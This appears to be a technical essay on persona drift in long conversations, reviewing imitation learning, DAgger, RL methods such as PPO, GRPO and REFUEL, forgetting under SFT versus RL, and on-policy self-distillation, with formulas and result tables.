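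Their solution was *DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a model to imitate the expert's examples.
2. Let the model act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and repeat from step 2.

With one lap of new data per round, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never fell off after fifteen.

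Applying DAgger to a persona would mean letting the model play Casey in full conversations and having a person or a more capable model write what Casey should have said at each turn. After the line about the party, the correction might be "Actually, I'll probably just stay home. Sorry.", which would give the model an example of recovery to learn from. DAgger is still imitation and uses no reward, so avoiding compounding error doesn't necessarily require RL.

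After enough rounds, at least one of the models that DAgger produces satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single model could achieve on the situations collected over $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a term that doesn't grow with $T$. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When $u$ is a constant, the cost grows in proportion to the length instead of its square. When a single mistake can ruin everything after it, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the advantage disappears.

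For personas, the size of $u$ depends on how consistency is measured. With prompt-to-line consistency, it is at most 1, because an expert who takes over after the party line can stay in character, and the judge will pass every line the expert writes. With line-to-line consistency, every later line about dreading crowds could score 0 for contradicting the party line, so one slip could lose almost all of the conversation's score even if the expert writes every line after it.

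### When imitation doesn't compound errors

Rajaraman and colleagues asked whether a better algorithm could avoid quadratic growth. In the setting they studied, there is a finite list of possible situations and the learner has to find out separately what the expert does in each one. They proved that for every algorithm there is some task on which the expected loss is at least of order

$$\frac{|S|\,T^2}{N}$$

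where $|S|$ is the number of situations and $N$ is the number of demonstrations. This holds even if the learner can question the expert as it goes along, as DAgger does. In a situation that never came up in training, the learner knows neither the expert's choice nor where its own choices would lead, and a task can be designed so that such gaps are as costly as possible. The bound is weaker if the learner already knows how its actions change the situation.

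A language model doesn't learn each situation separately. It can apply what it learned about Casey's answers at turn 5 to a similar question at turn 50, because it uses the same parameters at every turn. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this can remove the quadratic growth. They analysed imitation with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss that SFT uses. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

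$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

In this formula $J$ is total reward, so the left side is how much less reward the trained model $\hat\pi$ earns than the expert. $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $n$ is the number of training conversations, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different models that training could choose from. The conversation length $T$ doesn't appear. If each in-character line earns 1, then $R = T$, and the expected number of in-character lines lost relative to the expert grows only linearly with $T$.

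In their proof, Foster and colleagues treat each conversation as a whole. Until the imitator first disagrees with the expert, its conversation is one that the expert would have produced. The chance of at least one disagreement in a conversation is therefore the same whether it is measured on the imitator's histories or the expert's. They show that this chance depends on the number of training conversations but doesn't have to increase with their length.

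This is consistent with the earlier bound, which takes the slip rate per turn as given. At a fixed rate of 1%, about 45% of 60-turn conversations contain a slip. But a longer training conversation gives the model more lines to learn from, which can lower that rate. If only 10% of conversations contain a slip, whatever their length, then on average at most 10% of lines are out of character, even if the model never recovers from a slip. Consistency can still fall within a conversation, from nearly 1 at the start to 0.9 at the end.

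The conditions matter a good deal for dialogue:

- *The model must be able to represent the expert.* If it can only approximate the expert, a remaining error per turn can bring back the dependence on length. A stricter requirement, that some available model closely matches the expert over whole conversations, avoids this.
- *The expert must be predictable.* People and language models can answer the same question in many ways. For such experts, the number of conversations needed can grow with the square of the length in the worst case. It grows linearly if no single choice makes much difference to the expected total, which is again a condition about recovery.

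Foster and colleagues tested the theory on several tasks. Length made little difference to how well the model controlled a simulated walking figure or played the Atari game BeamRider. Errors increased with length in a simple text task, where the model had to close a series of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task itself, since closing a longer series correctly takes a more complex model. Holding a persona for longer might be similar, because the model has to stay consistent with more earlier statements.

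They also prove that DAgger and similar methods can't improve on ordinary imitation in every case without further assumptions, though they expect interaction with the expert to help in many practical problems. The theory therefore leaves open whether SFT on long, consistent conversations would produce a drifting patient. This is another reason to run the control that Abdulhai and colleagues left out, SFT on only the lines the judge had approved.

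Experiments on text generation have also cast doubt on the idea that errors must accumulate. In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2021), Tianxing He and colleagues had language models continue both real text and text the models had written themselves. If exposure bias were severe, the continuations of real text should have been much better. The difference was limited and didn't seem to grow as the text got longer, and the models showed some ability to recover from poor beginnings.

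These were older models writing open-ended text, and a model can return to fluent prose without returning to character. A model playing a depressed patient might write a cheerful reply that is perfectly fluent, and if it has lost track of the persona, nothing in that reply would prompt a correction. The same method would work for personas, though. An experimenter could give the model a 50-line history in which the patient is always in character, and compare its next line with the one it writes after 50 lines of its own. If both lines were equally out of character, the drift would come mainly from the length of the history, perhaps because attention to the prompt decays, and little of it from compounding error.

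### Own replies and own histories

RL only partly solves this problem, though it is often said to solve it because it trains the model on its own output. A training example for dialogue has two parts, the history and the reply. Trainers often take a stored conversation, have the current model write only the next reply, and reward that reply, so only the reply is on-policy. A model trained this way, even with PPO, never has to continue from its own earlier replies, so the shift between training and use remains.

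Such training could still help by making slips rarer. At a slip rate of 0.1% per turn, a model that never recovered would average about 1.8 out-of-character lines in 60 turns. The training could also give the model practice in recovering, since stored histories can contain mistakes. In the conversations that Abdulhai and colleagues collected, roughly a quarter of the patients' lines were out of character. If their PPO model trained on single replies to these histories, as one of their two descriptions of the training suggests, it would have earned rewards for returning to character after other models' slips. Histories from a perfectly consistent patient would not have given it this practice.

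Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, tested the difference between stored histories and the model's own. They trained Llama 3 8B as an assistant in conversations of up to five turns, with Llama 3.1 70B playing the user. GPT-4 then compared its conversations with those of the original model after each turn. They used three training algorithms: RLOO (a simple RL method), DPO, and REBEL, an earlier method by members of the same group. In both versions below, the current model wrote the replies that it trained on, and training adjusted only the last turn. The figures are win rates against the original model at the first and fifth turns:

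| Algorithm | Stored histories | Model's own histories |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 48.4% → 42.6% | 46.2% → 46.2% |
| DPO | 56.2% → 48.8% | 56.8% → 52.4% |
| REBEL | 60.0% → 48.4% | 55.2% → 57.8% |

With all three algorithms, the change in win rate from turn 1 to turn 5 was more favourable for the models trained on their own histories, by an average of 7.7 percentage points. Each win rate comes from 500 test conversations, so the standard error of that average is roughly 2.6 points if the results are independent.

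However, the two versions also differed in the length of their training conversations. Only 3.2% of the conversations with stored histories had five turns, compared with 20% of those with the model's own histories. Each dataset had about 64,000 conversations, so the first contained roughly 2,000 fifth turns and the second roughly 13,000. More training on late turns could explain much of the advantage. The comparison lacked a control that used stored conversations written by the original model with the same mix of lengths.

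A second experiment by Gao and colleagues comes closer to this control, because the user's questions came from existing datasets and the mix of conversation lengths appears to have been the same for every method. For both RLOO and REBEL, using the model's own histories raised the win rate by 0.5 to 0.6 points on one dataset and by 3.0 points on the other. These gains are small enough to be noise. The experiment could also have missed a real effect. Many of the conversations had only one turn, so there was no earlier reply to continue from, and the paper gives no separate results for late turns.

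Their own method, REFUEL, also takes account of what happens later in the conversation. The current model talks to the simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn, then produces two different continuations from there to the end. Training minimises

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid s)}{\pi_t(y\mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi(y'\mid s)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s)}\right] - (r - r')\right)^2$$

where $s$ is the shared history, $y$ and $y'$ are the two replies at the chosen turn, and $r$ and $r'$ are the rewards for the two complete conversations. $\pi_t$ is the model that produced them, and $\eta$ controls the size of the update. If the conversation that began with $y$ ended better, $y$ becomes more probable relative to $y'$. A reply can therefore gain credit for making good later turns more likely. REFUEL's win rate rose from 55.2% at the first turn to 58.6% at the fifth.

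This is the best direct evidence that practice on the model's own histories helps in long conversations, but it supports the claim about personas only indirectly. GPT-4 judged the general quality of an assistant's answers, and the conversations lasted only five turns. A steady win rate shows only that the model keeps its lead over the original one, so both could be getting worse. Gao and colleagues left out PPO because its separate value network needs too much memory.

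Practising on its own histories also can't teach a model to recover from a slip if it never recovers during practice. When every line after a slip gets a reward of 0, PPO has no successful recovery to make more probable. REFUEL is similarly guaranteed only to match policies whose conversations the training data already covers. The SFT stage before PPO may matter for this reason, because if a model playing a patient returns to character even one time in ten, PPO can reinforce those recoveries.

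### Conversations longer than any in training

Compounding error can occur even when conversations are no longer than those in training. Longer conversations add a second kind of shift. At line 100, a model trained on 20-line conversations has to follow a persona set out much further back than any it saw in training. This shift would exist even if every earlier line were perfectly in character, and training the model on its own 20-line conversations wouldn't remove it.

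*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), by Tianzhe Chu and colleagues, gives one reason to expect RL to cope better. In one task, a model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a second task, the model had to find a route through city streets, and the test changed how it had to express directions. RL improved performance under the unfamiliar rules, and SFT made it worse. However, RL started from a model that had already received some SFT, which taught it to answer in the right format.

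Later work suggests that the title overstates the difference. Xiaofeng Lin and colleagues, in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), found that much of the failure came from training with one fixed set of instructions. When they varied the instructions, SFT models learned to follow new rules. Training on worked reasoning also helped the models with puzzles harder than those they had seen. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), by Hangzhan Jin and colleagues, reports that performance under unfamiliar rules rose and then fell during SFT, and that RL restored most of what had been lost. Comparisons of SFT and RL can therefore depend on when SFT stops and how varied its data is.

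None of these experiments tests longer conversations. The new rule for counting kings is in the prompt from the start, whereas in a long conversation the persona stays the same and more text follows it. Varied training data may help here too, and SFT on conversations of many lengths should do better at line 60 than SFT on short ones.

Abdulhai and colleagues don't test this kind of shift either, because they trained and evaluated their models on the same four lengths, from 10 to 60 lines. They could have tested whether RL generalises to longer conversations better than imitation by training every model on conversations of up to 20 lines and evaluating them all at 60 lines and beyond.

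## Does reinforcement learning change the original model less, and would that prevent drift?

Besides compounding error, another possible explanation for PPO's advantage is that reinforcement learning changes the original model less than SFT does, and so preserves more of its abilities and habits. There is fairly good evidence that RL causes less forgetting, although recent work suggests that part of the gap comes from poorly tuned SFT. This evidence doesn't show whether a smaller change also reduces drift, and for an assigned persona it may not.

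### Less forgetting for the same gain

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a small chat model, separately on maths, chemistry questions and tool use. They trained some copies with SFT on correct answers, which came from DeepSeek R1 for maths and GPT-4o for chemistry. They trained others using GRPO without a KL penalty, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, coding and instruction-following. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can, using REINFORCE, an older RL algorithm, and checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

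A method can appear to forget less just because it has learned less. To allow for this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best old-task scores that each method reached at a given new-task score. As new-task scores improved, old-task scores hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT, most steeply in maths, where even small gains came with large drops. Larger Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off when trained on chemistry with SFT.

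To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers needed many more training runs than was practical with language models, so they built a small image task. A simple network first learned to label both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. It then trained further on digits alone, where any even number was a correct label for an even digit, so that several answers could be right, as when a chat model answers a question. The researchers produced about 500 trained versions of the network per method, counting checkpoints partway through training, and measured how much each had forgotten about clothing.

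Forgetting followed one curve for both SFT and RL when plotted against

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[\text{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the trained one, and $x$ is an input from the new task $\tau$. A quadratic curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). The size of the change in the network's weights explained only 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. This is useful in practice because an engineer can measure it without any data from the old tasks.

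Shenfeld and colleagues call this relationship an "empirical forgetting law", but acknowledge that they can't explain why a larger shift on the new task damages old abilities. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined Qwen 2.5 3B after training on science questions and found that RL preserved more of the attention heads' original function than SFT did, though RL learned the new task more slowly. The paper also notes that KL divergence in the outputs doesn't fully predict forgetting.

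### An example with three replies

Suppose a model answers a question with reply A, B or C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and both B and C are correct. One way to make it always correct is to discard A and scale up the other two in proportion, which gives B 0.75 and C 0.25. The KL divergence from the original is

$$0.75\log\frac{0.75}{0.3} + 0.25\log\frac{0.25}{0.1} \approx 0.92$$

Another way is to imitate a teacher who always gives C. The divergence is $\log(1/0.1)$, or about 2.30. Both models are always right, but the second has moved much further from the original model, which rarely gave C.

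No model that is always correct can get closer than 0.92. If $p$ is the original distribution, $S$ is the set of correct replies and $q$ is any distribution over correct replies only, then

$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \text{KL}(q\,\|\,p_S) - \log p(S)$$

Here $p(S)$ is the original probability of a correct reply, 0.4, and $p_S$ is the reweighted distribution. Giving up A requires a divergence of at least $-\log 0.4 \approx 0.92$ from the original model. Imitating the teacher adds another 1.39 because it also gives up B.

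Shenfeld and colleagues use this formula to prove that, under certain conditions, RL with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to whichever correct policy is closest to the original. The proof treats each round of RL as reweighting the model's replies by reward and then fitting the model to the result. The proof requires a class of models with a convenient mathematical structure, which neural networks generally lack.

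Even the three-reply model can miss the closest solution if RL trains it with ordinary gradient steps. Suppose the model has one adjustable score per reply and there is no sampling noise. It produces B more often than C, so RL reinforces B more. By the time A has fallen to 1%, B is at about 95% and C at 4%. The divergence from the original model is then 1.02, although 0.86 would have been enough for the same accuracy. SFT that imitates the teacher until A and B are both at 1% gives a divergence of 2.16, so RL still ends up much closer to the original.

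All these divergences are calculated with the trained model first, as in the proof, whereas the forgetting law puts the original model first. In the law's direction, removing A completely gives an infinite divergence. With A left at 1%, the divergence is 2.09 for the proportional reweighting and 3.25 for the imitator with A and B both at 1%, so the reweighting still diverges less. In the image task, the proof's direction predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.93, nearly as well as the law's direction. But the proof and the law concern different quantities, so the proof doesn't directly explain the law.

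### Where the training data come from

RL differs from SFT both in using the model's own replies and in learning from wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two differences by training the language model on chemistry with four methods:

| | Model's own replies | Fixed dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and wrong replies | GRPO | SimPO |
| Correct replies only | 1–0 REINFORCE | SFT |

SimPO is an offline preference method that compares a correct reply with a wrong one. The 1–0 version of REINFORCE has the model generate replies and trains it only on the correct ones. This version of REINFORCE had about the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as GRPO, while SimPO resembled SFT. On-policy data therefore seem to matter more than negative examples, at least for one model on one task. KTO, like SimPO, is offline and uses negative examples, so this result gives little reason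 to expect its labels on bad replies to reduce forgetting.

Two results from the small image task limit the case for RL, because they show that SFT could retain as much as RL or more when its data led to a solution close to the original network. First, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the labels that would make the network fully accurate while changing it as little as possible. In the three-reply example, the equivalent dataset would contain B three times as often as C. SFT on the calculated labels forgot less than RL did. Second, they used SFT to train a network on the outputs of an RL-trained network, and it matched the RL-trained network on both old and new tasks.

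### Forward and reverse KL

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about on-policy data in *Retaining by Doing* (a separate study from TRACER, the work on simulated customers). They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: IFEval, which tests instruction-following; MMLU, which tests general knowledge; or Countdown, a number puzzle. When Llama 3.1 8B trained on MMLU with SFT, it gained 11.1 points on that test but lost an average of 38.5 on others. With GRPO, it gained 14.6 points and lost nothing elsewhere. On IFEval, SFT gained more than GRPO (25.2 points compared with 18.4) but lost far more elsewhere (27.8 points compared with 3.4).

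Chen and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the trained model with an ideal model $\pi^*$, instead of with the original. SFT on replies from $\pi^*$ minimises the *forward* divergence $\text{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$. RL with a KL penalty minimises the *reverse* divergence $\text{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, with the ideal model given by

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

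where $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

Forward KL is large when the trained model gives almost no probability to something the ideal model often produces, so minimising it pushes the trained model to cover everything the ideal one does. Reverse KL is large when the trained model often produces something the ideal model almost never does, so minimising it can leave the trained model concentrated on one peak, or *mode*, of the ideal distribution, without covering the others. On this account, RL should forget more, because losing an old mode may raise reverse KL only slightly.

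This expectation held in a simulation with bell curves when the trained model had only one curve, while the ideal distribution had one for old knowledge and another for the new task. Training with forward KL, the counterpart of SFT, caused slightly less forgetting than training with reverse KL, the counterpart of reinforcement learning. By the time the model overlapped with 90% of the new curve, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.64 with forward KL and 0.70 with reverse KL.

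The result reversed when the model had two curves. Reverse KL moved the second curve onto the new task and left the old one almost unchanged. Forward KL moved some weight away from the old curve, and the old overlap fell by 0.12. Chen and colleagues argue that a large language model is more like the two-curve case because it already has many modes. They also found that reverse KL began to damage old knowledge when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

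The simulation has limits as an explanation. Its forward-KL model trained only on samples from the new task, while its reverse-KL model sampled from both of its own curves and so kept practising the old task. A language model doing RL on maths questions doesn't practise its old tasks, because every prompt is about maths. The results also depended on the learning rate. Forward KL caused severe forgetting at a high rate, and at a low rate it hadn't learned the new task by the end of the run.

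Chen and colleagues' experiments on language models provide more direct evidence. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference to forgetting, except in Llama models trained on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, without GRPO's way of calculating advantages, learned less than those trained with GRPO but usually forgot almost as little. Chen and colleagues also tried SFT on replies that the model generated afresh at the start of each pass through the data. This matched ordinary SFT's performance on the new task and caused little or no forgetting.

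A version called Self-SFT generated its replies only once, from the original model, and kept the correct ones. It forgot a great deal, which is surprising because keeping only the original model's correct replies is the reweighting that gives the smallest possible KL divergence. A model that fitted this dataset closely should have stayed near the original. Yet Llama 3.2 1B had a divergence of 39.3 after Self-SFT on MMLU, compared with 4.1 after GRPO. Something in the training, possibly large steps or overfitting to particular replies, must have moved the model further than its data required.

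Chen and colleagues also question how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between the two was 0.52. When the 1B Llama model was trained on MMLU, SFT on another model's answers moved it further from the original than Self-SFT did, with a divergence of 48.4, but the model lost fewer points on other tasks (28.9, compared with 34.6 for Self-SFT). The correlation is low partly because it pools very different tasks, and divergences on Countdown were often in the hundreds. KL divergence distinguished GRPO from both kinds of SFT much better than it distinguished the two kinds of SFT from each other.

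### Skipping what the model can't learn

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text, on seven question-answering tasks in a row. On average, a task's final score was 10.4 points below its best score during the sequence with SFT, and 2.3 points below with GRPO. After all seven tasks, the SFT model's score on science questions had fallen from 95.2% to 76.1%, while the GRPO model's had fallen from 95.6% to 93.0%.

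Their explanation is that RL updates the model selectively. In GRPO, if the model's replies to a question are all wrong or all right, every advantage is zero and the question doesn't change the model. SFT pushes the model towards the given answer every time, even if the answer is far beyond what the model can currently produce.

Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both present their results as evidence against Lai and colleagues' explanation. Shenfeld's group describes that explanation as learning from negative examples, while Chen's describes it as a particular way of estimating advantages. Neither description quite fits the current version of Lai and colleagues' paper, and both groups' results are compatible with selective updating. The 1–0 version of REINFORCE also makes no update when all its replies are wrong. When they are all right, it pushes the model towards each reply,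 but these pushes cancel out on average because the replies came from the model itself. Selective updating may therefore be one way on-policy data limit change.

One of Lai and colleagues' experiments only weakly supports their account. Before training on each task, they removed the questions that the model had never answered correctly. Average forgetting with GRPO rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. GRPO would already have ignored those questions at first, so removing them shouldn't have reduced forgetting much, but it isn't clear why forgetting increased. Each result comes from a single run, so the difference may be noise.

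GRPO also learned some tasks less well. On questions about pathology images, SFT raised the score from 21.8% to 62.2%, while GRPO raised it only to 41.3%. A model that changes less on a task can be easier to preserve, and unlike Shenfeld and colleagues, Lai and colleagues didn't match the methods for how much they learned. Lai and colleagues also used a learning rate for SFT that was ten times the one for RL.

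RL didn't preserve every ability either. With ReMax, another RL method, the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 47.5% to 35.4% when the model reasoned before answering. GRPO without a KL penalty preserved accuracy on the seven tasks, but training had to be restarted several times from earlier checkpoints. The model's score on a test of whether it reports objects that aren't in an image also fell, from 86.6% to 74.2%, when it reasoned first. So the penalty may still be useful, even if it isn't the main reason that models forget less with RL.

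### SFT with smaller steps

The learning rate sets how large each training step is. Engineers usually choose the rate that scores best on the new task, even if it damages the model's other abilities. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that this practice has made SFT look worse than it is. They repeated two of the tasks from *Retaining by Doing* with the two Llama models, and added an SFT version with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. Smaller batches let the model take more steps over the same data, which can make up for each step being smaller.

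The table gives the gain on the new task, followed by the average change on the other tasks, in percentage points:

| Model and task | SFT, settings that forgot heavily | SFT, retuned | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

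Retuning SFT removed most of its forgetting in all four cases. On MMLU with the 8B model, SFT then matched GRPO on both learning and retention. GRPO kept an advantage in the other three cases, though on IFEval with the 1B model it retained more but learned less. Joshi and colleagues didn't search for better GRPO settings, and tuning it too might have widened the gap again.

These results weaken the comparisons by Chen and colleagues and by Lai and colleagues more than the one by Shenfeld and colleagues. Joshi and colleagues got good retention with learning rates between 0.000005 and 0.00003 and batches of 16 or 32. Shenfeld and colleagues included several such combinations in their search and compared only the best results. The RL advantage they found is therefore harder to attribute to bad settings, though Joshi and colleagues didn't repeat those experiments with the 3B model.

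RL seems to make it easier to retain old abilities, but careful SFT can sometimes do the same. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting when robot models learned a series of tasks by RL, and severe forgetting when they learned by SFT instead. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) cites earlier evidence that low learning rates partly reduce forgetting in SFT, and looks for the cause in how training proceeds. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) proposes an offline method that limits the KL change at each round by training towards a gradually moving target.

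### Would a smaller change keep a persona stable?

All these studies test a model on separate benchmark questions after training, so they measure forgetting and not drift.

The closest they come to conversation is a test by Chen and colleagues on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4's answers as the reference. Llama 3.1 8B won 41.6% of comparisons before training. These are the results after training on each task:

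| Trained on | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 23.5% | 43.1% |
| MMLU | 11.6% | 41.2% |
| Countdown | 0.0% | 42.0% |

The SFT model trained on number puzzles was no longer useful as a general assistant, while the RL models kept their general chat ability. Abdulhai and colleagues similarly found that PPO training barely changed their model's AlpacaEval-2 score. The SFT model would probably also be bad at following a persona prompt, but it would be bad from its first reply rather than getting worse over the conversation.

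If a developer trains a model for something unrelated to personas, such as maths, and the training changes the model only slightly, its behaviour in conversation should stay roughly the same, including any tendency to drift. A model can also keep most of its old abilities on average but lose one that matters here, such as following instructions. Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on legal questions with an on-policy distillation method. The method did better than SFT on average across the old tasks, but the model's score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, still fell from 73.3% to 50.0%, about the same as with SFT.

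Training a model to hold a persona is different, because the original model's behaviour is part of what needs to change. If the original model's next line is in character with probability $p$, making it always in character requires a KL divergence of at least $-\log p$, by the formula from the three-reply example. Abdulhai and colleagues' scores give rough estimates of $p$ for the untrained patient of 0.74 in lines 1 to 10 and 0.44 in lines 41 to 60, so the minimum KL divergence rises from 0.30 to 0.82. Training therefore has to change the model most at the turns where the original model drifts most.

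A KL penalty can therefore preserve some of the drift. With a reward of 1 for an in-character line and 0 for any other, the ideal model $\pi^*$ given earlier satisfies

$$\frac{p^*_t}{1-p^*_t} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

where $p_t$ and $p^*_t$ are the chances of an in-character line at turn $t$ for the original and ideal models. The penalty allows training to multiply the odds by the same factor at every turn. With $\beta = 0.5$, which makes the first row of the table match PPO, the results are:

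| Lines | Untrained | Smallest change for perfect consistency | Best result with penalty | PPO, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 11–20 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 21–40 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 41–60 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The penalised patient is much more consistent than the original but still becomes less consistent as the conversation goes on. This calculation treats each line separately and keeps the untrained model's conversation histories. A more consistent patient would produce more consistent histories, which could raise its later scores. The rough agreement with PPO may also be a coincidence, since the estimates are noisy and Abdulhai and colleagues may have used a different penalty or none.

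Without a penalty, a model that earned the full reward at every turn would not drift, however much the original model did. RL's tendency to stay close to the original would affect only which in-character lines the model used. For example, a model playing a patient might keep the original's vocabulary and sentence length but lose its sudden optimism. The reward at late turns would prevent the drift, while closeness to the original would limit the side effects of training.

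Training a model to depart from its default assistant behaviour in one role doesn't have to damage that behaviour elsewhere. A model's probabilities depend on its prompt, so training can change them a lot when the prompt describes a depressed patient and hardly at all when a user asks for help with a spreadsheet. This may be easier if the original model already has a distinct way of playing characters, like the second curve in the simulation. If it plays every character as a slight variation on the assistant, training it to be gloomy could make the assistant gloomier. The single-curve result suggests that RL would have no advantage in that case, though a simulation with bell curves is weak evidence about personas.

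### Evidence that would connect forgetting and drift

Researchers could test directly whether smaller changes to the model protect against drift by training many copies of one model to play the same personas, some with SFT and some with RL, at a range of learning rates. They would then measure each copy's KL divergence from the original, its loss on unrelated benchmarks, and its persona consistency at every turn of a long conversation. If smaller changes do protect against drift, copies with a smaller divergence should lose less consistency between early and late turns. The researchers would need to compare copies that are equally consistent at the start of the conversation, because a copy that has barely learned the persona will also have a small divergence.

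A test should also use different starting models, such as one that holds its personas well and one that drifts. If staying close to the original model preserves its behaviour, copies of the drifting model that diverge little from it after training on an unrelated task should still drift. If they became steadier than the original, something other than closeness would have to explain it.

Abdulhai and colleagues' study lacked a control trained with SFT on judge-approved lines. This control could also separate the effect of RL from the effect of staying close to the original model, if the original model wrote the lines for every turn and training used a low learning rate. Those lines would be the equivalent of the ideal dataset in the image task. If the resulting patient stayed in character for as long as a PPO patient with the same KL divergence from the original model, closeness and good data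 would be enough. If it drifted more, RL would be contributing something else, such as practice at continuing from the model's own mistakes.

An easier first step is to take models already trained with SFT or RL on maths or general knowledge and compare them with the original model on the eight-round test that Li and colleagues used for system prompts. If a trained model follows its prompt less well than the original from round 1, it has lost some of its ability to follow instructions. If it starts as well as the original but declines faster, the training has increased drift.

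## Is it the reward that helps, or training on the model's own outputs?

PPO differs from ordinary SFT in at least four ways. It trains on replies the model has just written, it makes bad ones less likely, its reward can measure consistency directly, and it can credit a reply for what happens in later turns. Abdulhai and colleagues changed all four at once when they compared PPO with SFT. Several other methods change only one or two.

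### A model that teaches itself

*Distillation* trains a student model to match the probabilities of a teacher model. *OSPD* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used on-policy self-distillation to train Qwen 2.5 7B to play characters from books. In this method, the teacher is a copy of the student that is given more information. For Sherlock Holmes, the teacher gets a profile of about 1,800 tokens, which mentions his monograph on tobacco ash. The student gets a summary of about 80 tokens, which describes little more than a brilliant, arrogant detective in Baker Street.

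Training repeats these steps:

1. The student writes the character's side of a dialogue, with an untrained Qwen model as the other speaker.
2. The teacher reads the same dialogue along with the full profile. At each token of the student's replies, it computes the probability it would have given to every possible next token.
3. GPT-5.1 discards replies and dialogues that are badly out of character, about 28% of what the student writes.
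4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
5. The teacher's parameters move slightly towards the student's, so the teacher improves slowly as well.

The loss for step 4 is

$$\sum_k\Big[(1-\alpha_k)\,\text{KL}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_T)+\alpha_k\,\text{KL}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_S)\Big]$$

where $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the $k$-th token. The weight $\alpha_k$ is near 0 where the teacher is confident and near 1 where it is unsure. At a catchphrase or a fact from the profile, the student learns to commit to what the teacher would write. At a greeting, where many words would do, it learns to keep the teacher's variety. Xu and colleagues also add an ordinary SFT loss on existing character dialogues, at half the weight.

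The method has no consistency score to maximise. Its loss compares the two models one token at a time, so no credit passes from a later turn back to an earlier one. The method does use GPT-5.1 as a judge, but removing its verdicts lowers the score on CharacterBench, a role-playing test, only from 3.51 to 3.47 out of 5.

### Less drift than with PPO

Xu and colleagues measured prompt-to-line consistency, on a scale from 0 to 100, in dialogues of 10 to 60 turns:

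| Method | Trains on its own replies? | CharacterBench (1–5) | Fall in consistency from 10 to 60 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | No | 3.00 | 22.0 (82.0 → 60.0) |
| Offline distillation from a 72B model | No | 3.27 | 16.5 |
| Multi-turn RL (PPO) | Yes | 3.39 | 12.0 (86.0 → 74.0) |
| OSPD | Yes | 3.51 | 5.2 (88.2 → 83.0) |

A turn here seems to include a message from each speaker, so the longest dialogues would be about twice as long as those Abdulhai and colleagues used. PPO lost about half as many points as SFT, which supports the original claim. But OSPD drifted least, even though it has no reward for consistency and assigns no credit across turns, so neither seems necessary for a fairly steady persona.

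The two methods that train a model on its own replies led to less drift than the two that don't. Xu and colleagues isolated this difference better than the table does, by keeping OSPD's teacher but replacing the student's dialogues with text from elsewhere. The CharacterBench score fell from 3.51 to 3.29, the largest loss from removing any one component. This shows that training on the model's own dialogues improves role-playing in general, but they don't give a drift curve for that version, so we can't tell how much it slows drift.

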